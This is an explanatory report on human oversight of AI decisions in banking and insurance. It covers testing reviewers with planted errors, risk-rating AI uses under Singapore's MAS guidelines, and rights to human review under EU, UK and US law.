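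AESIA would allow planting errors only in test environments, before launch and in later training, because a planted error in live work could lead to a real one. This is safe but less realistic, since reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. Airports test screeners during live work. Their software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener that the image was fake. A bank could also test reviewers during live work if its software reliably stopped planted decisions before they took effect. It would have to be very sure of that for instant payments.

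The errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. Staff can easily learn to spot a misplaced decimal point, but that won't help them notice when a model underestimates the risk of seasonal businesses. Random audits are a good source of realistic examples.

Planting errors takes staff time, and reviewers may resent it if managers use it to catch them out. No published study seems to have measured whether planted errors make finance reviewers more vigilant.

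### Measuring the catch rate

Planted errors give a firm a set of outputs it knows are wrong, which ordinary work rarely provides. The *catch rate* is the share of these errors that a reviewer spots. A firm should look at it together with the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

An individual reviewer's catch rate is unreliable when it is based on only a few planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, her rate is 80%, but her true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If a whole team catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. A bank can therefore use the catch rate to judge a review process long before it has enough data to rank its staff fairly.

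Planting many errors also makes them easier to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a bank plants errors in one file in ten and its model is wrong on one in a hundred, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the real errors than of the planted ones.

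### Judging overrides

A bank can also check how often its reviewers' overrides turn out to be right, but this measure rewards caution, even when caution leaves more mistakes in the final decisions. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 decisions wrong. One reviewer overrides only the ten most obvious mistakes, so all ten overrides are right, but 90 mistakes remain. Another overrides 100 decisions, and 70 of those overrides are right. She leaves 30 mistakes and adds 30 new ones, for a total of 60.

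How accurate a reviewer's overrides need to be also depends on their direction. The bank in the referral example breaks even at a default risk of 11.8%. When a reviewer rejects applicants the model would have approved, she saves the bank money if more than 11.8% of them would have defaulted, even if most would have repaid. When she approves applicants the model would have rejected, the bank makes money only if more than 88.2% of them repay. If 85% repay, most of her overrides are right, but they still lose the bank an average of €220 per loan.

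The bank never learns how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so it could instead choose at random which files to review, much as LendingClub did in *Second Opinions*.

For example, to measure the value of review as a whole, a bank could take 2,000 files it would normally refer to reviewers, send them half and let the model decide the rest. If the reviewed files earn an average of €210 per application and the others €150, review is worth €60 per file, or €10 after a €50 review cost. Each average has to include rejected applications, counted as zero, so the bank doesn't need to know what rejected borrowers would have done. But this takes years for long loans, and it doesn't identify which overrides were good.

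### Reading time per case

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because most software already records it. It is good for detecting approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the files, such as 40 long files approved in ten minutes. It is much less useful for ranking reviewers who do read the files, because a slow reviewer may be thorough or may have left a file open while away, and an experienced one may need only a minute for an easy case. In the coarsening experiment, specialists decided most accurately with the 50% cutoff, although they spent less time on each application than with the exact score.

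A minimum time wouldn't help much either, since reviewers can open a file and wait. A firm can learn more by comparing how long each reviewer spends on files with planted errors and on ordinary files. If a reviewer spends as long on both and misses the errors, she probably isn't noticing anything odd. If she slows down on the files with errors but still approves them, she may have doubts that she doesn't feel able to act on, and her manager should ask her why.

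## How do firms and supervisors set the level of human control for each use?

Firms usually rate how much harm each use of AI could do, then apply stricter controls to the uses with higher ratings. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on this approach for every kind of financial firm in October 2026. A rating mainly determines how thoroughly a firm should test and monitor a system. Whether a person should approve each output depends more on how quickly the firm has to decide and whether it can undo a mistake.

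### From a list of uses to a set of controls

*Risk materiality* is a firm's rating of how much harm an AI use could do. To rate its AI uses, a firm first needs a list of them. Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) reports that under MAS's draft guidelines, each entry would record the AI's purpose, data and rating, the people responsible for it, and whether anyone had validated it. The firm would also name a control function to make sure that departments identify AI in the same way. This matters because a supplier can add an AI feature to software that the firm has used for years, and staff may not think to report it.

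The list should separate uses, even when they share a model. A bank might use one fraud model both to hold suspicious payments for an hour and to close customers' accounts. The error rate could be the same for both uses, but a wrongly closed account does far more damage than a payment held for an hour. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, made this point in its response to the draft and asked MAS not to use "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably.

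ASIFMA also wanted a shorter record for low-risk uses, because a full entry for every AI feature would take a lot of work. That seems reasonable, but a firm can't know that a use is low-risk until someone has listed and assessed it.

The next step is the rating, which the draft split into *inherent* risk, the risk before any controls, and *residual* risk, the risk that remains after them. The firm then chooses controls to match. A low-risk use might need only a named owner and a short test, while a high-risk use might require independent validation, continuous monitoring, trained reviewers and a plan for working without the system.

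Some uses won't meet all the requirements by the planned launch date, so someone must be able to approve exceptions. ASIFMA argued that firms should be able to deploy AI before they finish evaluating it if they have piloted it on a small scale. Such an exception is safer with a cap on the number of cases and an expiry date. Otherwise it could go unreviewed for years, as Citigroup's raised trading threshold did.

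Finally, the firm has to repeat the rating when the use changes, such as when it adds a data source or a new group of customers. It also has to repeat the rating when an outside supplier changes the AI product. ASIFMA reported that firms are concerned about suppliers making frequent changes without telling them. A bank can partly protect itself by running the same test cases every week and checking whether any answers have changed.

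### Who decides what

Financial firms commonly divide these decisions among "three lines of defence". The business that uses the AI is the first line, the risk function is the second, and internal audit is the third. The exact division varies, but a sensible version looks like this:

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Board | How much AI risk the firm will accept, and any uses it rules out |
| Senior management | The rating method, the minimum controls for each rating, and who is accountable |
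| Business owner, such as the head of mortgages | Whether to propose a use, what rating to suggest, and how reviewers will work |
| Risk function | Whether the rating and controls are good enough, and whether to allow an exception |
| Internal audit | Whether the other groups followed the process and whether it works |

The business owner knows the use best but also has the strongest reason to give it a low rating, since a low rating means a quicker launch and fewer reviewers. The risk function therefore needs the power to raise the rating or stop the launch, and it should have to approve any later cut in the number of reviewers. If the head of mortgages doubles each officer's caseload, human review becomes a weaker control, even though the inventory will still show that a person approves each loan.

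Auditors have to stay out of these approvals, or they would later be checking their own decisions. They can test the process by picking some uses from the inventory and asking for the evidence behind each rating. They should also look for AI that is missing from the inventory, for example by checking software suppliers' invoices.

ASIFMA thought the draft gave boards too much detailed work, and wanted boards to set strategy and risk limits while managers ran the process. It also objected to a proposal that firms with material AI risk set up a dedicated committee from several departments, arguing that most firms already have a committee that could do this. Either arrangement could work if the committee includes someone who understands the system and someone who can refuse to launch it.

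### Singapore's guidelines, from draft to final version

MAS developed the guidelines after reviewing AI at major banks in 2024 and discussing it with financial firms, according to its statement on the draft, which Mondo Visione republished. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), the paper from that review, describes widespread use of AI to detect fraud and money laundering and to automate routine checks. MAS released the draft for consultation on 13 November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026.

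The AI risk-management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects firms to oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines aren't legislation, so breaching them isn't an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it judges how risky a firm is.

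The clearest change from the draft is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months. ASIFMA did not object to 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but it also recommended considering a longer or phased timetable. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should now meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists what falls under each date:

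| Date | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls over each system's life cycle, and adequate skills and capacity |

The draft placed the inventory and the ratings under risk management systems, and human oversight under life-cycle controls. If the final version keeps this structure, a bank could rate a use as high-risk in October 2027 and have another year before MAS expected its human oversight to meet the guidelines. The order makes sense because a firm needs the rating to choose the controls. But a bank already running a high-risk system would be unwise to wait a year before checking whether its reviewers catch errors.

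MAS also gave more prominence to AI from outside suppliers. Its statement on the draft listed this among the life-cycle controls, but in October 2026 it was one of the four main expectations. The draft already said that a firm remains responsible for the risks of AI it buys. It called for firms to use their own data to test such AI, and to test further where the supplier disclosed too little. ASIFMA wanted MAS to limit these duties to AI that a firm buys directly, since nearly every supplier now uses some AI in its own work.

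Guidance on AI agents will take longer. According to Tan, MAS plans to ask firms in 2027 what more they need. Meanwhile, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) describes a separate framework of safeguards for agents that MAS is working on with the industry.

### Impact, complexity and reliance

MAS's draft named three dimensions that firms should cover when they rate a use:

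- *Impact* is the harm that a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others.
- *Complexity* is how hard the AI is to understand and predict, which also depends on how new the technology or the use is.
- *Reliance* is how far the firm depends on the AI's output, including how much the AI does without a person.

A firm has to score its reliance on a model carefully, because it is easy to count the same reviewer twice. Suppose a mortgage model wrongly recommends approval for 40 applicants a year and each of these loans would cost the bank €30,000, so the inherent risk from these errors is €1.2 million a year. The bank might lower its reliance score because an officer signs off every loan, and then subtract the effect of that sign-off again when it calculates the residual risk.

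Even a bank that counts the officers only once needs to know what share of these errors they catch. If they catch 80%, the residual loss is €240,000. If they catch 15%, it is €1.02 million, and the sign-off has hardly changed the risk. The bank can estimate the catch rate by planting errors. Until it has done so, the prudent choice is to rate the use as if the officers caught very few errors.

### The argument over complexity

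Most ASIFMA members did not want complexity to be one of the main dimensions. They argued that it does not reliably indicate how much harm an AI system does in practice. A simple model can seriously affect customers, while a complex internal tool may be nearly harmless. They also thought complexity would become less useful as the technology developed, particularly if firms had to treat every AI agent as complex.

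How much this matters depends on how a firm combines the scores. Suppose it scores each dimension from 1 to 3 and compares two uses:

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that rejects mortgage applicants below a certain income | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Language model that summarises internal meetings | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the firm rates each system by its highest score, both get a 3, and the note-taker is subject to the same controls as a rule that decides whether people can buy a home. If the firm adds the scores, the rule gets 7 and the note-taker gets 5, which is too close. Without complexity, the totals are 6 and 2. ASIFMA preferred to base the rating mainly on impact and reliance, and to adjust it for the system's characteristics and novelty.

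Firms have good reason to keep complexity as a factor in some form. If two systems have the same impact and the firm relies on them equally, the more complex one is likely to have errors the firm hasn't found. ASIFMA stated that regulators around the world are giving complexity less weight, but the UK is at least a partial exception. In its model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to grade models by both materiality and complexity.

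Complexity is probably most useful for deciding how much testing a system needs, and is a poor reason to add a human reviewer. An officer can check a fixed income rule by hand, but she can't do that with a language model, so her approval adds less protection where the complexity score is highest. The firm would often do better to limit what the complex system can do.

MAS reported "strong support" among respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk, but neither Tan nor Xinhua reports how MAS answered the objection to complexity. ASIFMA's proposal and the draft would often lead to the same controls. They differ most for internal tools built on language models. Firms have a great many of these tools, which are complex but usually have little impact.

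### Automation bias and decision fatigue

The draft would require more than a person's presence. Lexplosion Solutions reports that MAS wanted human oversight to account for automation bias and *decision fatigue*, the decline in the quality of people's decisions after they have made many. Firms would also have to document interventions and have a process for reviewing them. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* adds that the people overseeing AI would need the authority to intervene.

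A bank could meet the last of these on paper with a sentence in a job description. Automation bias and fatigue are harder to address because the bank needs evidence of how its reviewers behave. It could compare the share of errors they catch early and late in a shift, since testing them only on quiet mornings would probably overestimate that share. Records of interventions won't include the wrong outputs that reviewers let through, so the bank should also keep the results of random audits.

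The draft mentioned kill switches, and ASIFMA replied that these may not be feasible for some systems. It suggested alternatives, such as slowing the system down, disabling part of it or sending cases to a fallback. Firms have reason to settle this in advance. For example, if a bank switches off its card fraud model without a fallback, it must either let every payment through or refuse them all. Falling back to an older set of rules would catch less fraud but keep the cards working.

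### The MindForge handbook

MAS's guidelines describe what firms should achieve and leave much of the method to them. The companion *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook* gives more practical detail. Twenty-four banks, insurers and other firms developed it with MAS in the MindForge project, and MAS published it on 20 March 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) explains that the toolkit covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, and includes case studies from the participating firms. Its four sections follow the structure of the draft guidelines.

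Case studies can show how other firms rated a similar use, which no list of principles can do. But they come from firms that volunteered, and probably from projects that went well. They may also reflect what large banks can afford. ASIFMA asked MAS for simpler templates that smaller firms could use for the inventory and the ratings.

Four days after MAS published the handbook, Singapore's bank association issued another handbook on guardrails for generative AI in banking, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. A bank in Singapore therefore has to reconcile official guidelines with two industry handbooks. It should give priority to the guidelines, because MAS will judge the bank against them and finished them after both handbooks came out.

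### Singapore's grid of severity and probability

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, which two government agencies published in 2019 and updated in 2020, has an earlier and much simpler method for companies of all kinds. A company uses a grid of the severity and probability of harm to choose between a human in, over or out of the loop. It can lean towards leaving people out if both are low, but should lean towards having a person approve each decision if both are high.

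The grid is quick to use and deals directly with the person's position, which a materiality rating does not. But it can mislead a firm that makes millions of decisions. If a card system wrongly blocks one payment in 1,000, the probability of harm to any one customer is low, but a bank that handles a million payments a day still blocks 1,000 legitimate ones daily. A firm should therefore apply the grid twice, once to a single decision and once to a day when the whole system performs badly.

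The probability is also hardest to estimate where it matters most. A bank may rate the chance that its software wrongly closes a money-laundering alert as "low" because it has seen few such errors, but it may have seen few only because it rarely looks for them.

Besides the two numbers, the framework tells companies to consider whether they could reverse the harm and whether a person could realistically take part in the decision. It gives high-speed trading as a case where having a human in the loop isn't feasible.

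### The United States, the Financial Stability Board, Britain and Hong Kong

American bank supervisors treat most of these questions as *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. For 15 years, their main guidance was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 replaced in April 2026. The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which meant that people with the knowledge, independence and influence to change a model should examine it critically.

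SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank can follow it for the model that scores a borrower, but not for the language model that writes a memo about the borrower, even if the loan officer pays more attention to the memo. The bank still has to manage the language model's risks under its general duties. It could apply the same kind of independent challenge to both models, which would be safer than treating the language model as ordinary office software.

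The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, published a set of sound practices for consultation in 2026. It counts the feasibility of human oversight as a risk factor. Under this approach, a trading system that nobody can check in time is riskier to use, so the firm has to compensate with something else, such as hard limits, rather than simply leave people out.

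The Board asked whether its practices were comprehensive and clear enough. IMDA, the Singapore agency behind the severity grid, replied in its *Response to Consultation* by pointing to its comments on AI agents. Agents are difficult for any method that relies on a person reviewing decisions one at a time.

British regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In its model risk principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. The principles formally apply only to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so many smaller lenders and payment firms fall outside them.

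Hong Kong's regulators have been more specific about the person's role. In August 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. That November, the Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice and research from language models as high-risk, and required a person to check such output for accuracy before it reached the client. These rules are easier to follow than a rating method, but they depend on how carefully the person checks. A tired adviser who approves 60 AI-written recommendations in an afternoon complies with the rule but may miss errors that harm clients.

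### Four uses, rated

The ratings below apply MAS's three draft dimensions to four common uses. They are illustrative, and a firm with different customers or systems could reasonably assign other ratings.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Blocking card payments | Medium for one payment, high in total | Medium | High | High |
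| Approving mortgages | High | Medium | High for clear cases | High |
| Closing money-laundering alerts | High | Medium | High | High |

Three of the four get the same rating, so all three need thorough testing, regular monitoring and a senior person accountable for them. But putting the reviewer in the same place in each would be a mistake.

| Use | Time to decide | Can the bank undo a mistake? | Who would notice it? | Human control |
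|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | Hours | Easily | People who were there | They correct the notes |
| Blocking card payments | Seconds | Usually | The customer, at once | On the loop, with staff to take calls |
| Approving mortgages | Days or weeks | Not easily once it has lent the money | The bank, perhaps years later | In the loop for middling risks, with audits of the rest |
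| Closing money-laundering alerts | Days | Only partly, since the money may have gone | Probably nobody | In the loop for all but the weakest alerts, with audits of those |

A separate reviewer for AI-written meeting notes would cost more than the mistakes. The draft guidelines excluded some simple uses, such as summarising research, though ASIFMA found the boundary unclear. The main danger is that people come to rely on the notes for a new purpose. If a wealth manager starts using the same tool in client meetings, and the summary becomes the official record of how much risk the client will accept, one missing "not" could lead to an unsuitable investment. The bank then needs to rate the use again, even though the software is the same, and the adviser should check the record with the client.

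**Card blocking.** Having people approve a million payments a day, at 20 seconds each, would take about 5,600 hours of work, or some 800 employees working seven-hour days. Customers will report individual mistakes, so staff should watch the totals. If the system normally blocks 500 payments an hour and suddenly blocks 1,500, either an attack is under way or the model has a fault, and someone needs the authority to switch to the fallback rules before finding out which.

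**Mortgage approval.** The bank has time for human review, and the amount at stake easily justifies an hour of an officer's work. The referral calculations, though, supported sending officers only the applications with middling risk. Some applicants may still have a legal right to a human decision, whatever their risk. The bank should handle appeals within days, because a wrongly rejected applicant may lose the house to another buyer before she wins her appeal.

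When software closes money-laundering alerts, wrong closures can go unnoticed because launderers won't complain about them. The need for human control is especially easy to underestimate here because automation seems to remove only dull work. A bank that lets software close its weakest 10,000 alerts a month needs to audit a random sample of the closures. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% were wrong, it needs to audit 299 closures if it finds no errors, or 473 if it finds one. Even a 1% error rate would mean 100 alerts a month wrongly closed, so the bank may decide on a stricter limit, which requires more audits.

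The alert system also shows why a firm should rate each action separately. An analyst can correct the software when it passes her an alert, but nobody reviews the alerts it closes. A bank could reasonably let the software raise alerts freely and still restrict its ability to close them.

### Where speed and reversibility change the answer

Speed matters less when the firm can undo the decision. A bank can block a card instantly, but a mistaken block mostly causes delays and embarrassment that a phone call can end. Releasing an instant transfer is just as fast, and the money may be in another country a few minutes later. Even if the same fraud model made both decisions with equal accuracy, the bank should give it much more freedom to hold money than to send it.

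When a decision is both fast and hard to reverse, a person cannot approve it in time or repair it afterwards. The firm has to set limits in advance, as Citigroup's New York desk did with its hard block on the value of a basket of shares. It can also slow the decision down or refuse to automate it.

Delaying an automated decision gives a person time to review it, but the review costs money. Suppose a bank holds 2,000 large transfers to new payees each day for an hour, where payment rules allow this, and 1% of them are fraudulent. If each fraud would cost €8,000, the total loss would be €160,000. Reviewing all 2,000 transfers at €10 each costs €20,000, so reviewers must stop at least one in eight frauds to cover their cost, and more if honest customers mind the wait. If they stop fewer, the bank should hold fewer transfers and select those more likely to be fraudulent.

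Errors that are easy to reverse one at a time can also become hard to reverse as they accumulate. A bank can apologise to one customer whose card it wrongly blocked, but if it blocks 200,000 cards on the Saturday before Christmas, shops lose sales and some customers can't get home. Similarly, a lender can correct one mispriced loan far more easily than three years of them. For decisions like these, the firm should set a limit on the total across all cases as well as on each case, and decide beforehand who must act when the system reaches the total limit.

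## Does a legal right to a human decision-maker protect customers?

A legal right to human review is most likely to help a customer who can tell the reviewer something the model didn't know. It helps much less if the reviewer sees only the model's output, and does nothing for customers who never ask for a review. EU law restricts important decisions made by software alone. British law now allows most such decisions if customers can ask for a person to review them afterwards. American federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but doesn't require a human decision-maker.

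### A refused loan under EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application that no employee has reviewed.

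The lender may still let software decide in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with Anna.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests.
- She has given explicit consent.

In each situation, Anna must at least be able to put her case, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. "A right to a human decision-maker" somewhat overstates what she has, because software can refuse her first and a person looks at her file only if she asks.

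The contract exception may soon widen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on it even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council announced its agreed position on the whole legislative package in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position. The present Article 22 applies until the two institutions pass a new law.

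### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, which makes it less clear who decided. In one German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information to companies, which made the decisions themselves.

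The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because Schufa would owe the woman no explanation for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't give her one without knowing how Schufa had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle that applies even if the customer doesn't invoke it. A bureau whose scores lenders rely on this heavily therefore needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

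The ruling's reach depends on how lenders use scores. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, points out that the CJEU relied on this description. If a bank's analysts review middling applications themselves, the score may not count as the decision for them.

A high refusal rate among applicants with bad scores doesn't prove that a lender's staff simply follow the score. If the score is accurate, a careful officer will also refuse nearly all of them. A court could learn more from files in which something contradicted the score, such as a payslip showing a new job. If the lender refused those applicants just as often, its staff were probably just following the score.

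### An explanation the customer can use

A later case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a much smaller contract, costing €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The information the firm then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which didn't explain the refusal.

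In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The firm can't meet this demand by sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. It also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complex to explain.

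The CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell Anna, "We would have approved the loan if your monthly income had been €2,600 instead of €2,200, or if you had not missed a payment in March." If she didn't miss a payment in March, she knows what to dispute. But many changes might have reversed the decision, and a lender could mention only the ones that sound most reasonable.

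A firm that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that national law can't decide this in advance, as an Austrian law did by generally denying access when a trade secret was at stake.

The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand. A lender therefore has to know why its model refused an applicant before it can explain the refusal. If a language model writes the explanation, somebody must check it against the scoring model.

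### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers individual decisions. The Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance is also high-risk. These categories don't include AI that detects card fraud or prices car insurance.

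The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. This is a large exception in lending, where HIIG found that most credit checks still run on fixed rules. Article 22 has no such exception, so Anna has the same rights whether the lender used a neural network or a simple income rule to refuse her.

Article 14 of the Act, which AESIA reproduces in its guide, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias". The supplier builds measures for this into the system or specifies what the user should do. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

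None of this entitles Anna to a human decision on her loan. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, so a lender might comply by having staff monitor approval rates and step in when something looks wrong. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must confirm each one.

Article 14's duty on automation bias is also fairly weak. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A lender could claim to meet it with a slide in a training course, though the research on training suggests this would hardly change what reviewers do.

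Lenders and insurers have more time to prepare than they expected. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The new date for credit scoring, insurance pricing and the other uses on the same list is 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The law firm adds that this date is fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

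These rules apply to a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without having to meet Article 14.

The Omnibus made two other changes that affect human review. Firms previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. Firms that use high-risk AI can also now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Checking for bias this way may protect customers more than another reviewer would, because an officer who sees one file at a time can hardly notice that a model treats a whole group more harshly.

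### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, a British lender has been able to let software decide on most loans without meeting one of the three EU exceptions. It still has to tell the customer about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a life insurer that wants software to reject applicants because of their medical history has gained little.

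In the United States, neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles a credit applicant to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must state its specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't specific enough. If the lender used a credit bureau's report in refusing her, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau, and she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

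| If software refuses Anna a loan | EU | UK | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software decide alone? | Only under an exception | Yes, with limits on sensitive data | Yes |
| Can she find out why? | Yes, she can ask for an explanation | The lender must give her information about the decision | Yes, the lender must give specific main reasons, at least on request |
| Can she get a person to review it? | Yes | Yes | No general right |

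The American duty to give reasons applies whether a person or software refused the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the decision was solely automated, so a European lender has a reason to put an employee's name on each refusal. Article 86 of the AI Act reduces this problem by giving customers a right to an explanation when a firm bases an important decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final decision.

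American applicants can also lose out when their credit report is accurate. Suppose the lender's stated reason for refusing Anna is "income too low", but she has just returned from parental leave and her salary is back to normal. The bureau's report contains no error for her to dispute. She can write to the lender, but federal law doesn't require anyone there to reconsider.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

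A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 and the CJEU cited in Dun & Bradstreet, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a firm must consider how far the decision relied on profiling (using software to evaluate a person from her data). Ministers can make more detailed rules. California's privacy regulations, whose requirements for automated decisions apply from January 2027, set a fuller test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the state's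 privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders hold.

At the bank in HIIG's case study, the front-desk staff would fail these tests, because they can't change a red-light refusal. The risk analysts who decide the yellow files would probably pass.

An officer who signs 200 refusals a day is harder to classify. She may have the training and authority to reverse any of them, but with two minutes per file she can't consider all the relevant data. A court should therefore look at her caseload as well as her job description.

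Even a reviewer who passes all these tests may miss most wrong refusals, because the tests cover only what she is able and allowed to do.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, makes the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to correct algorithms' errors and biases. He argues that research shows people mostly can't do this, even when the rules require "meaningful" oversight, and that the rules do harm by giving false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

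Green wrote about governments, but much of his argument also applies to banks. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, a rule that merely required a human decision-maker wouldn't have removed the AI's bias.

But his claim about people's abilities is too broad for lending, because reviewers in some of the field experiments improved on a model's decisions.

Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems depends on what would happen without them. A rule that allows a bad scoring model with a human reviewer leaves customers worse off if the regulator would otherwise ban the model. But the rule hardly legitimises the model if lenders would otherwise use it with no reviewer, as American federal law allows. Green's argument is therefore strongest against rules that replace a stricter test of the model itself.

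### Staff who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had made those mistakes more likely.

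A loan officer with 200 files a day could end up in the same position. If a newspaper finds that the bank has been refusing creditworthy women, the bank can reply that a trained officer made every final decision. But she had only a few minutes for each file and could not see the pattern, and her managers had chosen the model and set her workload.

Under the GDPR, the bank is responsible for how it uses personal data and must show that it complies, so it can't pass its legal liability to the employee who signs off on a decision. It can still discipline her or let the public blame her. Her signature may also harm applicants, who lose their rights under Article 22 if the bank persuades a court that she made a real decision.

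### What a person can do for a refused customer

Supporters of human review can reply that a person can consider new facts. In the lending studies, people improved on a model mainly when they had information it lacked. A customer who contests a refusal often supplies such information, such as a letter confirming her return to work or proof that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. The evidence therefore supports a right to review on request better than a rule that a person must approve every file. This evidence is indirect, however, because the studies tested loan officers' ordinary reviews, not customers' appeals.

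A right that depends on the customer asking also reaches few people. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants a year. If 5% of them ask for a review and half of those succeed, only 25 get their loans. Fixing a model fault that caused a tenth of the errors would help 100 people without any of them having to complain. The customers who complain may also be those with the most time, confidence and education.

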